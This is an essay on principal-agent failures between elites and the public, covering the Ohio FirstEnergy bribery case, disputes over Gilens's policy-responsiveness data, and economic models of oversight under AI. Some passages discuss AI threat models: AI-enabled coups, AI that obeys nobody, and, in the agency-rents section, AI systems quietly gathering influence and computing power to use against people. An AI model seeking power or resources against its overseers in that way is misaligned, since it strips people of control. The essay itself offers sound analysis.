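# Does AI Widen the Gap Between Elites and the Public, or Create a New Danger?

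## The dispute and the terms it uses

In any large society, most people leave public decisions to a small number of others. Legislators write the laws, officials carry them out, and executives run the companies everyone depends on. Some of these people serve themselves instead of those who rely on them, a failure that economists and political scientists have studied for decades as the principal–agent problem. Writers now disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect it. Some expect AI to make the failure larger or more frequent, and some expect AI to reduce it. Others argue that AI adds a different danger, in which a few people, or AI systems themselves, hold power that nobody can take back. In this dispute, "elites" are people whose position lets them make or block decisions for many others: senior officials, legislators, executives, major owners and donors. "The public" is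 everyone subject to those decisions who has no such position.

### A bribery case in Ohio

In March 2017 the electricity company FirstEnergy and its subsidiaries began to pay $250,000 a quarter to Generation Now, a 501(c)(4) non-profit that the Ohio politician Larry Householder controlled. American law lets 501(c)(4)s spend money on politics without publicly naming their donors. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio described what followed in *Former Ohio House Speaker sentenced to 20 years in prison* (2023). Householder's circle spent millions of dollars on his campaign for Speaker of the Ohio House and on candidates they thought would back him. He spent more than half a million dollars on himself, including on credit card balances and repairs to a house in Florida. In return for nearly $61 million in all, he and his allies pushed through House Bill 6, a billion-dollar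 bailout of two nuclear plants that a FirstEnergy affiliate owned. Opponents then began to collect signatures for a statewide vote to overturn the law. Householder's side worked to defeat them, and the lobbyist Matt Borges paid a political operative $15,000 for information on how many signatures the opponents had.

A jury convicted both men in March 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the judge told Householder at the sentencing that his voters had been saying to him, "I'm choosing to trust you."

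Economists describe that kind of trust as a relationship between a principal and an agent. The principal is the party for whom something is done, here the voters of Ohio, and the agent is the party trusted to do it, here Householder. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave a definition that economists still use, in which one or more principals engage someone to perform a service and hand over some authority to decide. The agent would be of little use without that authority, but he can also use it to serve himself. Agency loss is the difference between what the principal wanted and what the agent delivered. In Ohio, the law's cost to utility customers is a better measure of that loss than the bribes, since the company paid the bribes. Kowalski, in *Supreme Court won't hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case*, puts that cost at about half a billion dollars, even though legislators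 repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021. Her figure leaves out whatever Ohioans would have gained from the clean-energy standards that the same law gutted.

Jensen and Meckling define "agency costs" as the sum of what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent (monitoring), what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding), and the residual loss that remains after both. Nobody can bring this sum to zero. If a principal pays for more monitoring only while each extra dollar saves more than a dollar of loss, some loss will remain. An electorate that monitors sensibly therefore tolerates some self-serving behaviour, so in a country full of AI, the evidence of AI's effect would be a change in the size of agency loss, not its existence.

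### The chain of delegation

Voters seldom deal with the person who finally acts for them. Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000) analysed parliamentary government as a series of delegations, in which the agent in each delegation is the principal in the next. A book of the same title by Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003) followed four of these delegations through 17 West European countries: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, from the cabinet to individual ministers, and from ministers to civil servants.

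The same two kinds of ignorance cause trouble at every link. With hidden information, the agent knows something the principal does not, such as his own honesty or the true cost of a programme. When this leads the principal to pick the wrong agent, economists call it adverse selection. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does in the job. The agent may then slack off or serve his own interests, which economists call moral hazard.

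Voters hear a legislative candidate's speeches and know the candidate's party, but they rarely know whom the candidate owes. Ohioans who voted for Householder's allies did not know who was paying for the campaigns. After the election, they could not see what Householder was doing as Speaker in return for the money.

Members of parliament who choose a prime minister have usually worked with the candidates for years and know far more about them than voters do, but the cabinet, once in office, decides much of what parliament hears. Strøm concluded that parliamentary government may be well suited to problems of adverse selection but is less certain to prevent moral hazard, and he thought that even its methods of screening candidates were decaying. Ohio elects its governor separately, so the nearest equivalent there is the House's choice of a Speaker. Householder got around that check by funding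 the campaigns of the people who would choose.

A prime minister depends on ministers who each know their own department better than any colleague does, and who can present its interests as the country's. Ministers in turn depend on civil servants, who know what the rules permit and what the work costs, and who make more decisions in a day than a minister could read. Sometimes the person delegating prefers not to know what is done. Fox and Jordan's *Delegation and accountability* models a politician who can either set a policy or leave it to an expert bureaucrat, and identifies conditions under which delegating gives the politician plausible deniability with voters.

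Losses can accumulate along the chain. If each of four agents delivered nine-tenths of what their principal asked, voters would receive about two-thirds of what they wanted (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This calculation holds only if every deviation hurts voters, but some help them. A civil servant who refuses a minister's corrupt order causes agency loss for the minister but prevents it for the public. A perfectly obedient machine in the civil servant's place would carry out the order, which is one reason the effect of AI on the chain is hard to predict.

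Companies have a parallel chain, from shareholders to directors to managers to staff. Adam Smith observed in 1776, in a passage Jensen and Meckling quote at the start of their paper, that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it as anxiously as they would their own. Ma (2025) lists the resulting problems as self-dealing, low effort, perquisites, and excessive growth and diversification. Shareholders do not know which better projects a manager passed over (hidden information) and cannot observe how hard he works (hidden action). Customers are in a weaker position because they appoint nobody. They too rely on managers to deliver what they cannot inspect, and their usual protection is to buy elsewhere.

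A household cannot easily leave its electricity network, so a public regulator acts on the customer's behalf, which links the political chain to the company chain. ABC News, in *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026), reported that FirstEnergy paid $4.3 million to the lawyer and lobbyist Sam Randazzo in 2019, shortly before the governor appointed him the state's top utility regulator. Prosecutors allege that the company's chief executive and its top lobbyist helped arrange the payment in exchange for favours. Randazzo died while facing charges, a first jury could not agree about the two executives, and the state indicted them again in June 2026. Ohio's attorney general said the two men had "hijacked" FirstEnergy. If he is right, managers failed their shareholders and a regulator failed ratepayers in the same transaction. The shareholders' company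 also had to pay a $230 million penalty.

### Why the failures persist

The textbook chapter *Citizens and elected leaders as principals and agents*, by CORE Econ, points out that an electorate, as a principal, has much the same tools as an employer: it can make the job worth keeping, monitor the work, and replace whoever does it badly. Four older arguments explain why these tools are far from sufficient.

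Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones, because each member has more at stake and cannot count on others to do the work. In an example from CORE Econ, lower tariffs on imported clothing would cost 500 clothing workers €1 million in total and save 2 million consumers €2 million. Each worker would lose €2,000 and each consumer would gain €1. The workers will campaign and hardly any consumers will send an email, so the legislator will hear mostly from the side with less at stake overall. House Bill 6 similarly benefited one company and spread the cost in small amounts across electricity bills.

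William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) argues that a government bureau can ask for more money than its work requires. Its chief has a reason to do so, because a bigger budget brings standing and influence. The legislature that funds the bureau has trouble detecting the excess because it usually has no rival supplier with which to compare costs.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic source on the capture of regulators. Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors and hold up prices, and that they tend to get the kind they want because they can offer politicians votes and money. Capture in this sense doesn't require a crime, and the payment to Randazzo, if it was a bribe, was a crude way to get something industries often obtain legally.

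Jensen and Meckling argued that company managers spend the firm's money on their own comforts because they do not own the whole firm. A manager who owns 5 per cent pays only a twentieth of the price of an extravagant office but enjoys all of it, whereas a sole owner would pay the full price. They thought the same thing happened outside business, including in universities, unions and government bureaus.

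A further difficulty is that "the public" is many principals, some of whom are heard more than others. CORE Econ describes an experiment in which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 members of Congress to meet groups of constituents. All of the constituents had given money to campaigns, but only half of the requests, chosen at random, mentioned it. When the request mentioned the donations, 12.5 per cent of the groups met the member or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 per cent when it described them only as residents of the district. Because the choice was random, it is fairly clear that mentioning the donations caused the difference. Whether the meetings changed any votes is harder to establish, because donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them.

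### When a gap is not a failure

Some of the distance between policy and opinion polls exists for good reason, so that distance is not a reliable measure of agency loss. A court may go against the majority to protect an unpopular defendant or a small religious group, and a majority may well want courts to have that power. Voters also benefit from putting some decisions out of their immediate reach, and a rise in interest rates may serve them well even if they dislike it. A government facing re-election has reason to cut taxes or raise spending just before the vote and leave the inflation for afterwards, so many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates. The governors of the US Federal Reserve, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms. CORE Econ reports that countries with more independent central banks in the 1980s had lower average inflation over a 30-year period, although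 other differences between the countries could explain part of that.

Opinion is also an uncertain measure because many people answer survey questions about matters they have thought little about, and the wording can shift their answers. Jensen and Meckling measured residual loss against the decisions that would maximise the principal's welfare, which may differ from what the principal asks for. An official who overrides public opinion on those grounds may be using good judgement or making excuses, and outsiders cannot always tell which.

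Elites also disagree with one another. When banks, unions and manufacturers want different things, at least one of them loses, so a policy that most people opposed may be the result of one faction defeating another. Political scientists still argue about whose wishes American policy follows. Householder's appeal made a similar defence, arguing that he was keeping a campaign promise to FirstEnergy and that the First Amendment protects such promises. The government replied that the amendment does not protect the exchange of dollars for political favours, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026. Without the secret payments, it would have been hard to distinguish a Speaker who supported a local power company despite public opposition from a politician acting on his views about nuclear energy.

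### Four claims about AI

The amplification claim is that AI makes existing failures between elites and the public larger or more frequent without changing their nature. Matthew Butterick, an American lawyer and programmer, makes this claim in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He grants that AI creates some new risks, such as easier hacking, but he regards its effects on work and wealth as the continuation of something much older. There, he writes, AI "only needs to amplify existing trends". He takes the pattern from the political theorist Langdon Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester. The machine worked very well, but only large growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs were lost. Butterick expects AI to replace labour on a far larger scale. People without work would then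 come to depend on AI companies for cheap or free goods and would side politically with whoever supplied them, even if nothing malfunctioned and nobody acted with malice.

But he also warns of an irreversible change of political system, and he thinks the public has the upper hand only as long as AI companies need it more than it needs them. On this view, enough amplification would become a different kind of danger.

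The concentrated-power claim is that AI could let a few people hold power that elections, strikes, courts or refusal to obey can no longer check. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued for it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. AI that could do their work on command would remove that need.

The loss-of-control claim is that AI systems could come to steer outcomes against the wishes of all humans, elites included. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared humans to gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to humans and whose prospects now depend on what humans do. A misaligned AI pursues something other than what the people in charge of it intend. Davidson and his colleagues worry mainly about AI that obeys the wrong people, while Russell worries mainly about AI that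 obeys nobody. Evidence that AI systems reliably follow orders would therefore reduce Russell's worry but increase Davidson's. The gradual disempowerment argument holds that institutions stop serving people as AI replaces the human work those institutions depend on, which could leave either the wrong people or nobody in control of AI.

The narrowing claim is that AI could shrink the gap by making it easier for the public to watch, understand and instruct those who govern. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, easier monitoring lets principals do more of it, which reduces the residual loss. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a version of this claim in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggesting that AI could help people get the public services they are legally entitled to and so strengthen respect for democratic government. Butterick quotes this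 passage, without naming Amodei, and reads it as a bid for a huge government contract. Both men have a stake in the dispute, since Amodei's company sells AI and Butterick is co-counsel for plaintiffs in several AI lawsuits.

### Observations that would separate the claims

If the amplification claim is right, AI should lead to more bribes, more captured regulators and more padded budgets, while the means of correcting them work about as well as before. In Ohio, those means included a federal investigation that traced the money, a jury that convicted Householder, and a legislature that repealed the nuclear subsidy. Householder's side defeated only the voters' own attempt at repeal.

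To assess the concentrated-power claim, it is more useful to track whether these remedies still work than to count scandals, which could mislead. FirstEnergy paid bribes because a legislature could refuse the bailout and voters could reverse it. People who need nobody's consent have no reason to bribe anyone, so bribery might fall even as the public lost power. Better signs of that loss would be court orders that officials ignore without consequence, or strikes that no longer disrupt anything.

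The loss-of-control claim requires that elites lose control too. Ministers and executives would find that AI systems were not following their orders, and that they could neither stop nor replace those systems. An ordinary software fault can also make a system fail to follow orders, so the claim depends on elites being unable to stop or replace it.

The narrowing claim requires that failures shrink, even after counting what the public spends on the new monitoring. But better monitoring uncovers misconduct that would once have stayed hidden, so convictions could rise while corruption falls. Anyone who looked only at convictions would mistake this for amplification.

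Each of these observations means little unless we compare it with what would have happened without AI. Householder's scheme ran from 2017 to 2020 and did not depend on AI, so a similar scheme today would not by itself count against the technology. Butterick reports that American productivity grew 96.7 per cent and wages 91.3 per cent between 1948 and 1973, but that productivity has since grown 74.4 per cent and wages 9.2 per cent. Low wages are not in themselves agency loss, but he thinks that people who lose economic influence also lose political influence. The gap between productivity and wages began to widen decades before any company sold a chatbot. If it keeps widening at the same pace, AI has not amplified it, and if it widens faster, changes in trade, taxation or union law may be responsible.

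In some settings, researchers can get better evidence by comparing an agency that adopted an AI system with a similar agency that did not, or by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. Neither method can directly test the claims that a country could permanently lose control to AI or to a few people who command it, because neither has happened yet, and a clear case would come too late to be useful. Evidence about those claims has to come from parts of the argument that researchers can examine sooner, such as how past rulers treated citizens whose work and taxes they did not need, and whether today's AI systems follow the instructions of the people running them.

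## How closely policy follows public opinion

To show that AI widens the gap between elites and the public, one has to know how wide the gap was before. Political scientists usually look at responsiveness, meaning how much a policy's chance of adoption rises as public support for it rises. Nearly all researchers find that in the United States, popular proposals pass more often than unpopular ones. They disagree about whose support matters, and a reanalysis published in 2026 has cast doubt on the best-known answer.

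### Gilens's design and result

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that each asked Americans about a specific change in national policy. For each question, he estimated support among poor, middle-income and affluent Americans (the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles). He and his assistants then checked news reports and government records to see whether the change happened within four years.

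Gilens, in *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness* (2005), reported a moderately strong link between public preferences and government policy, with a strong bias towards people on high incomes. His fuller analysis in the book *Affluence and Influence* (2012) found that, across all the proposals, those with more support were more likely to be adopted. This held in every income group, though the relationship was steeper for the affluent (a coefficient of 0.49) than for the poor (0.31). But the groups mostly wanted the same things, so politicians who listened only to the affluent would have appeared to listen to everyone. Support among the affluent had a correlation of 0.84 with support among the poor and 0.94 with support among the middle group.

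To get around this, Gilens kept only the proposals on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the poor and the affluent, that left 723. The coefficient for the affluent hardly changed, at 0.46, while the coefficient for the poor fell to 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These are logistic regression coefficients, which are easier to read as probabilities. When support among the affluent rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the implied chance of adoption rises from about 20 to 47 per cent. The same increase among the poor raises it from about 34 to 35 per cent. Middle-income people did no better than the poor when they disagreed with the affluent.

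In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page used a single model to estimate the separate influence of middle-income citizens, the affluent and 43 powerful interest groups on which policies passed. With the affluent and the interest groups held constant, a proposal had about a 30 per cent chance of passing whether few or many middle-income citizens favoured it. When support among the affluent rose from one-fifth to four-fifths, the chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent. Gilens and Page pointed out that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want because the affluent want them too. Their interpretation was more careful than that of newspapers, which reported the results as proof that the rich rule.

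They also found, without separating the income groups, that changes favoured by 80 per cent of the public happened within four years only about 43 per cent of the time. This is partly because the American constitution deliberately makes new laws hard to pass, and partly because some popular proposals compete for the same money.

### Simpson's paradox

In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) reproduced Gilens's figures exactly and then argued that the 10-point rule had created the result. The problem is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of cases shrinks, disappears or reverses in the combined data.

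An invented example with four proposals shows how this can happen.

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 0.40 |
| B | 50% | 70% | 0.50 |
| C | 50% | 30% | 0.20 |
| D | 70% | 50% | 0.30 |

The rich support A and B more than the poor do, and the poor support C and D more. From A to B, support rises by 20 points in both groups and the chance of adoption rises by 0.10, or 0.005 per point. The same is true from C to D. So within each pair, adoption rises with support at the same rate for rich and poor. But a single line through all four proposals has a slope of 0.0075 for the rich and −0.0025 for the poor. An analyst who saw only these lines would conclude that politicians follow the rich and go slightly against what the poor want.

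The pooled lines are misleading because A and B, which pass more often than C and D, are at the low end of the poor's scale and the high end of the rich's. Their higher pass rate tilts the poor's line downwards and makes the rich's line steeper.

Gilens's 10-point rule has a similar effect on real proposals. If support for a proposal is more than 10 points higher among the affluent than among the poor, support among the poor must be below 90 per cent. If support is more than 10 points higher among the poor, their support must be above 10 per cent. The two sets of proposals therefore cover different ranges of support among the poor, and in Gilens's data the proposals that the affluent prefer are more numerous and more likely to pass.

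Enns tested the explanation in three ways. He first simulated 1,000 datasets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, with a true coefficient of 0.164 each, and analysed them as Gilens had. The typical estimate was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens found, so equal influence could have produced Gilens's numbers. But Enns had to build in the higher passage rate of proposals the affluent prefer, and much of the later argument is about what that rate means.

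In his second test, he went back to the real proposals and discarded some until the two sets covered the same range of support in the same proportions. The finding that policy did not respond at all to the poor and the middle disappeared. In the third, he kept all 723 proposals and added a variable marking the ones the affluent liked better. The coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

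Other researchers had applied the same rule to men and women and concluded that American policy ignores women's preferences or even moves against them. Enns found that a version of the rule that groups people by party would imply that federal policy had ignored Democrats and independents for two decades. These results are hard to believe, because women are more than half the electorate and Democrats held the presidency for eight of those years. They also make the original result look less secure.

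Enns warns against reading the corrected figures as evidence that American politicians listen to rich and poor equally. When he simulated policy that responded only to the affluent, the poor still seemed equally influential after his correction, and the same happened in reverse when he simulated policy that responded only to the poor. Even on proposals where the two groups' support differs by more than 10 points, the correlation between them is 0.60, which is too high to tell whose wishes count. The model that Gilens and Page used does not settle the matter either, because its results depend on the assumed amount of shared error in the opinion estimates, and nobody knows the true amount.

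### Do the affluent still have an advantage?

The statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the point about method but doubted that it changed the political conclusion. In an exchange with Enns, published as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), he noted that proposals are still more likely to become law when the affluent support them more than other people do. He thought this was much like what everyone had taken Gilens to mean. He also thought most readers had taken the headlines to mean that politicians listen more to the rich, not that other voters have no influence.

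Enns replied that many readers had taken the claim of no influence literally. He also denied that the higher passage rate is clearly an advantage, because a proposal can be more popular with the affluent than with the poor even when most of the affluent don't support it. In 1986, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. That proposal belongs to the set that passes more often, yet 83 per cent of the affluent did not support it. Enns added that politicians don't have the data to work out which income group favours each proposal more, and would have little reason to vote on that basis if they did, so something else must explain the pattern.

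The invented example shows why we can't choose between them from the numbers alone. Two different rules produce its four results exactly. In the first, each point of support from either group adds 0.0025 to the chance of adoption, and proposals that the rich prefer get a bonus of 0.20 from some other cause. In the second, every proposal starts at 0.10 with no bonus, each point of support among the rich adds 0.0075, and each point among the poor subtracts 0.0025. Enns would consider the second rule absurd, and it probably is, but the bonus in the first still needs an explanation.

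Enns's case is stronger for proposals that are popular or unpopular with the affluent than for those that are popular or unpopular with the poor. In his own adjusted model, if two proposals have the same support among the poor, the one the affluent like better has roughly three times the odds of passing. Eliminating the tax penalty on married couples and helping poorer students pay for college each had the support of 81 per cent of the affluent. Among the poor, 94 per cent supported the college aid and 52 per cent supported the tax change, yet the college aid belongs to the group of proposals with the lower chance of adoption. Poor voters lose out from this pattern even if politicians never ask what the affluent think.

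The political scientist Robert Erikson has suggested that the cause may lie in the wider political environment, including organised interests, the very rich and politicians' own views. FirstEnergy's payments in Ohio show how this could work. They swayed the legislature without changing the opinions of any income group, and a study like Gilens's would record only that a law had passed.

### The very rich are missing

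Gilens's affluent Americans are not an elite in the ordinary sense. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022. Enns points out that this is about what two public school teachers together earn in Bakersfield, California. People with that income cannot make or block decisions for many other people. There is no estimate of what billionaires or large donors wanted on any of the 1,779 proposals.

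Gilens and Page knew this and argued that the affluent could stand in for the wealthy. On 13 questions in a 2011 survey, the top 2 per cent of earners agreed much more closely with the top 10 per cent (a correlation of 0.91) than with the average respondent (0.69). But the top 2 per cent are still mostly professionals and managers, and in the main dataset the affluent agree with the middle more closely than that. Gilens and Page suspected that a small number of multimillionaires and billionaires accounted for much of the influence they had found. Enns and Gelman both think influence rises steeply at the very top. All of them therefore agree that the very rich matter most, but none of them has measured that group here.

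The comparison with organised interests comes closest to testing the influence of elites in these data. Instead of separating income groups, Enns examined the public as a whole and found that its opinion still mattered after accounting for the positions of interest groups. With every measure scaled from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 3.11 for public support, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. The difference between the public and business was within the margin of error. Because business positions have almost no correlation with public opinion, this comparison avoids the problem of correlated preferences that undermined the one between rich and poor.

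This evidence has other weaknesses. Politicians sometimes persuade the public to support what they already intend to do. Pollsters also tend to ask about proposals already on the agenda, so the data would miss the influence of a donor or company powerful enough to keep a proposal from being discussed. Kalla and Broockman's experiment with donors gives stronger evidence of causation, but it tested donors' access to officials rather than their effect on policy.

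### Who wins when groups disagree

*When do the rich win*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, takes a simpler approach to Gilens's data by counting how often the majority of each income group got its way. Most rich and most middle-income people were on the same side of a proposal more than 90 per cent of the time. When they were on opposite sides, the rich got their way in 53 per cent of cases and middle-income people in 47 per cent.

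If a tenth of the proposals divided the two groups, they disagreed on around 180, and the score was about 95 to 85. Chance could easily produce a margin that small. The count is also crude, because it treats a proposal that 51 per cent of one group supports the same as one that 90 per cent supports. And since most proposals fail, whichever group opposes change more often will win more often, even if it influences nobody. Still, the score would probably be more lopsided if the affluent dominated American policy as thoroughly as the headlines suggested.

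*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), a systematic review, reports that researchers who applied Gilens's design in Germany and the Netherlands closely reproduced his result. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Simpson's paradox can affect any study that keeps only the proposals on which groups differ.

Other studies measure congruence, or how often policy agrees with what a group wants. The blog post *No, capitalist liberal democracies – like the US – are not oligarchies* summarises two of them. Persson and Sundell found that policy in 30 European countries agreed with low-income citizens 53.7 per cent of the time, middle-income citizens 55.1 per cent and high-income citizens 57.1 per cent. Schakel and colleagues studied 43 countries and found that policy agreed with people with low income and little education 52.7 per cent of the time, against 57.6 per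 cent for people with high income and more education. Education seemed to matter more than income, and the largest gaps were on cultural questions such as immigration.

A difference of three to five points is too small to call oligarchy, but it may understate the inequality of influence. When the poor and the rich agree, a policy that follows the rich also counts as following the poor. The overall level of agreement between policy and public opinion is also striking, since a government that decided each change by tossing a coin would agree with the public half the time.

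The systematic review gathered 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. When the rich were compared with the poor, policy followed the opinions of the rich more closely in about two-thirds of comparisons, those of the poor in 12 per cent, and both roughly equally in 5 per cent. The remaining 18 per cent were ambiguous. When the rich were compared with middle-income people, policy followed the rich more closely in about 60 per cent of comparisons, usually by a smaller margin than over the poor.

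In nearly a third of the comparisons between rich and poor, policy appeared to follow the rich and move against the poor, but this result depended largely on the method. Its probability was 0.08 when researchers analysed each income group separately and 0.59 when they put several groups into the same model. The influence of groups with similar opinions is difficult to separate in a joint model, and surveys may also measure poorer people's opinions less accurately, which would overstate the influence of the rich. Even with separate models, policy followed the rich more closely about 68 per cent of the time. People on higher incomes therefore probably have some advantage, although the review also found hints that journals favour statistically significant results, which could make the advantage look larger than it is.

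The review's oddest finding is that the gap appears to be smaller in the United States than in other rich democracies. If campaign money were the main cause, the gap should be larger in the United States, because European countries have less private money in politics, as well as stronger unions and higher turnout. Elkjær and Iversen suggest instead that if richer people are better informed, their opinions may shift at about the same time as policy does, which would look like influence in a study of short-term changes. In 21 democracies, they found that year-to-year changes in social spending followed the preferences of the rich, while the long-run level of spending followed those of the middle class.

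### Politicians misjudge what voters want

Some of the gap may come from politicians' honest mistakes about what voters want, though all these studies treat it as a matter of whom politicians choose to serve. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American politicians, mostly state legislators and candidates, in 2012 and 2014. They asked politicians what share of people in their own district held particular views, covering nine issues in all, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. Politicians in both parties thought their voters were more conservative than those voters actually were, and Republicans overestimated this by more. In an early version of the study, which used only the 2012 survey, conservative politicians overestimated support for conservative positions by more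 than 20 percentage points on average.

In a study published in 2023, Jean-Benoit Pilet, Lior Sheffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Most of the representatives erred in the same direction, so a purely American cause, such as talk radio or the way American parties choose candidates, can't be the whole explanation. Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians generalise from the people who contact them, and found that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact them.

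Part of the error could be in the surveys, because people don't always vote the way they answer them. In 2016, for example, Maine voters narrowly rejected background checks on private gun sales, which large majorities of Americans support in polls. A legislator who expected opposition there would have seemed badly informed if judged by polls, even though the vote matched that expectation.

If legislators' ignorance of public opinion were the main problem, accurate information might be expected to help. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter tested this in two field experiments reported in 2021. They offered 2,346 American legislators access to an online dashboard showing their constituents' opinions. Only 11 per cent opened it, despite repeated invitations, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards. This is discouraging for the claim that AI could narrow the gap between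 elites and the public. AI can make it very cheap to tell legislators what voters want, but most of these legislators did not look at that information even when it was free.

### What AI would be amplifying

Estimates of how closely American policy followed public opinion before AI depend on the method. For the same 723 proposals, the estimated responsiveness of policy to the poor is 0.02 or 0.33, depending on whether the model includes one extra variable. A figure near zero in 2035 would therefore be evidence about AI only if the same method had given a higher figure for the period before it. Even a drop would be hard to attribute to AI, because the 1,779 proposals stop at 2002. Social media, the growth of unlimited political spending after 2010 and the widening split between the parties all came between those surveys and the first widely used chatbots, and any of them could have changed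 how politicians respond to voters.

Researchers could also detect only a very large change. Even with 22 years of surveys, Enns's estimate of 0.33 for the poor has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.53. If researchers repeated the study with as many new proposals and equally precise results, the coefficient would have to drop to about 0.04 before they could be confident that it had dropped at all. AI could therefore remove most of poor Americans' influence, on this measure, without producing a statistically significant drop.

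People have more influence to lose to AI if Enns is right that policy follows the public as a whole than if, as Gilens and Page concluded, average citizens never had any independent influence. On Gilens and Page's account, most Americans get their way because people somewhat better off want the same things, which they called democracy by coincidence. A household with two teachers' salaries, for example, has good reason to want what a median household wants, since both live on wages. But the amplification claim is mainly about the owners of companies and capital, whose interests may separate from those of everyone who works for a living. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright wrote in 2013 that finding out what such people want from government would take special surveys aimed at them. Unless those surveys are repeated over time, nobody will be able to tell whether policy has moved closer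 to their wishes.

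## Models of how AI changes oversight and persuasion

Surveys and policy records describe the gap between elites and the public before AI. To study how AI might change that gap, several researchers have built models. They assume what each party wants, knows and can do, then derive how the parties would behave. The conclusions depend heavily on these assumptions, and researchers have measured few of them.

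### The chance of detection

Economists who study crime often start by assuming that an official misuses his office when the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 50. If the chance of detection is 15 per cent, the expected penalty is 7.5, so he misuses his office. If journalists and voters use AI to search public records and raise the chance to 25 per cent, the expected penalty becomes 12.5 and he stays honest. If he uses AI to disguise the payments and lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 5 and he still misuses his office. Whether AI increases or reduces misuse therefore depends on who gets the better tools. If both sides used AI and the two changes simply added up, the chance would be 20 per cent and the expected penalty would equal the gain.

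The fall from 15 to 10 per cent does not change this official's behaviour, because he was already misusing his office. But a colleague with a smaller temptation, such as a bribe worth 6, would refuse it when the expected penalty is 7.5 and accept it when the expected penalty is 5. Better concealment would therefore bring in new offenders, as the amplification claim predicts.

The concentrated-power claim is more about the size of the penalty than the chance of detection. If courts became too weak to impose a penalty above 8, even certain detection would not deter an official who stood to gain 10. AI that helps the public watch its rulers achieves little unless some institution can still act on what the public finds.

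No one knows how much AI changes the chance of detection for either side. Researchers can count convictions, but to calculate the chance of detection, they would also need to count undiscovered misconduct. The rule also assumes that officials know the odds and weigh them calmly. Householder received a 20-year sentence, so either he thought detection very unlikely or he did not reason this way.

### Agency rents

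A principal can also discourage misconduct by paying the agent enough to make the job worth keeping. Economists call the part of this pay above the least the agent would accept for the work an agency rent. Suppose an agent would accept 10 for honest work, and he forfeits his pay if the principal catches him shirking. If the principal catches half of all shirkers, the pay must be at least 20, which leaves a rent of 10. If the principal catches only a quarter, the pay must rise to 40 and the rent to 30.

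AI could raise or lower the rents that agents collect. Rents would rise if AI agents took on work so complex that no person could check it, as they may. But copying an AI system is much easier than training another worker, so a principal could lower rents by choosing, among many near-identical agents, the one that demands least. An AI system draws no salary, but it could collect rent in the form of extra computing power for its own purposes.

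This research became part of an argument about loss of control. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and some of them seek influence for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this would require enormous agency rents, and that the large literature on principals and agents gave no reason to expect them. Christiano replied that the rents could be of ordinary size. AI systems would gradually use them to gain wealth and influence, and the serious harm would come later, when the systems used that influence against people. Models of agency rents don't cover that later harm, just as they wouldn't cover the harm from a palace guard who saves his wages to finance a coup.

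Another limit is that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent, even if he can't see which one the agent takes. But people who worry about misaligned AI fear it will find a harmful action nobody had thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett has pointed out that such a case is easy to model. For example, a principal might reward an AI system for cutting carbon dioxide without knowing of a chemical reaction that would do so and kill everyone. But the disaster follows directly from assuming that such an unknown reaction exists, so the model doesn't help estimate how likely it is.

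Economists also rarely model an agent who is cleverer than the principal, and they usually assume that courts will enforce the contract. That assumption would fail for an AI system too powerful to punish or a president who could ignore the courts. People might stop using AI systems they could not make follow instructions, but they would have to notice the problem while they could still stop. Kolt (2026), in the Notre Dame Law Review, examines AI agents using both agency law and economics, and argues that conventional solutions to agency problems have limits when applied to them.

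The theory is therefore most useful for the amplification claim, where AI agents resemble employees and institutions still work. Even there, no general figure exists for the size of the rent with AI, because it depends too much on the task and on how well the principal can monitor the work.

### Why an elite might want a divided public

Monitoring keeps officials' decisions close to what voters want, but elites who can change what voters want have less need to evade oversight. Policy could then match public opinion perfectly even if elites had shaped that opinion, and a study like Gilens's would find the government highly responsive.

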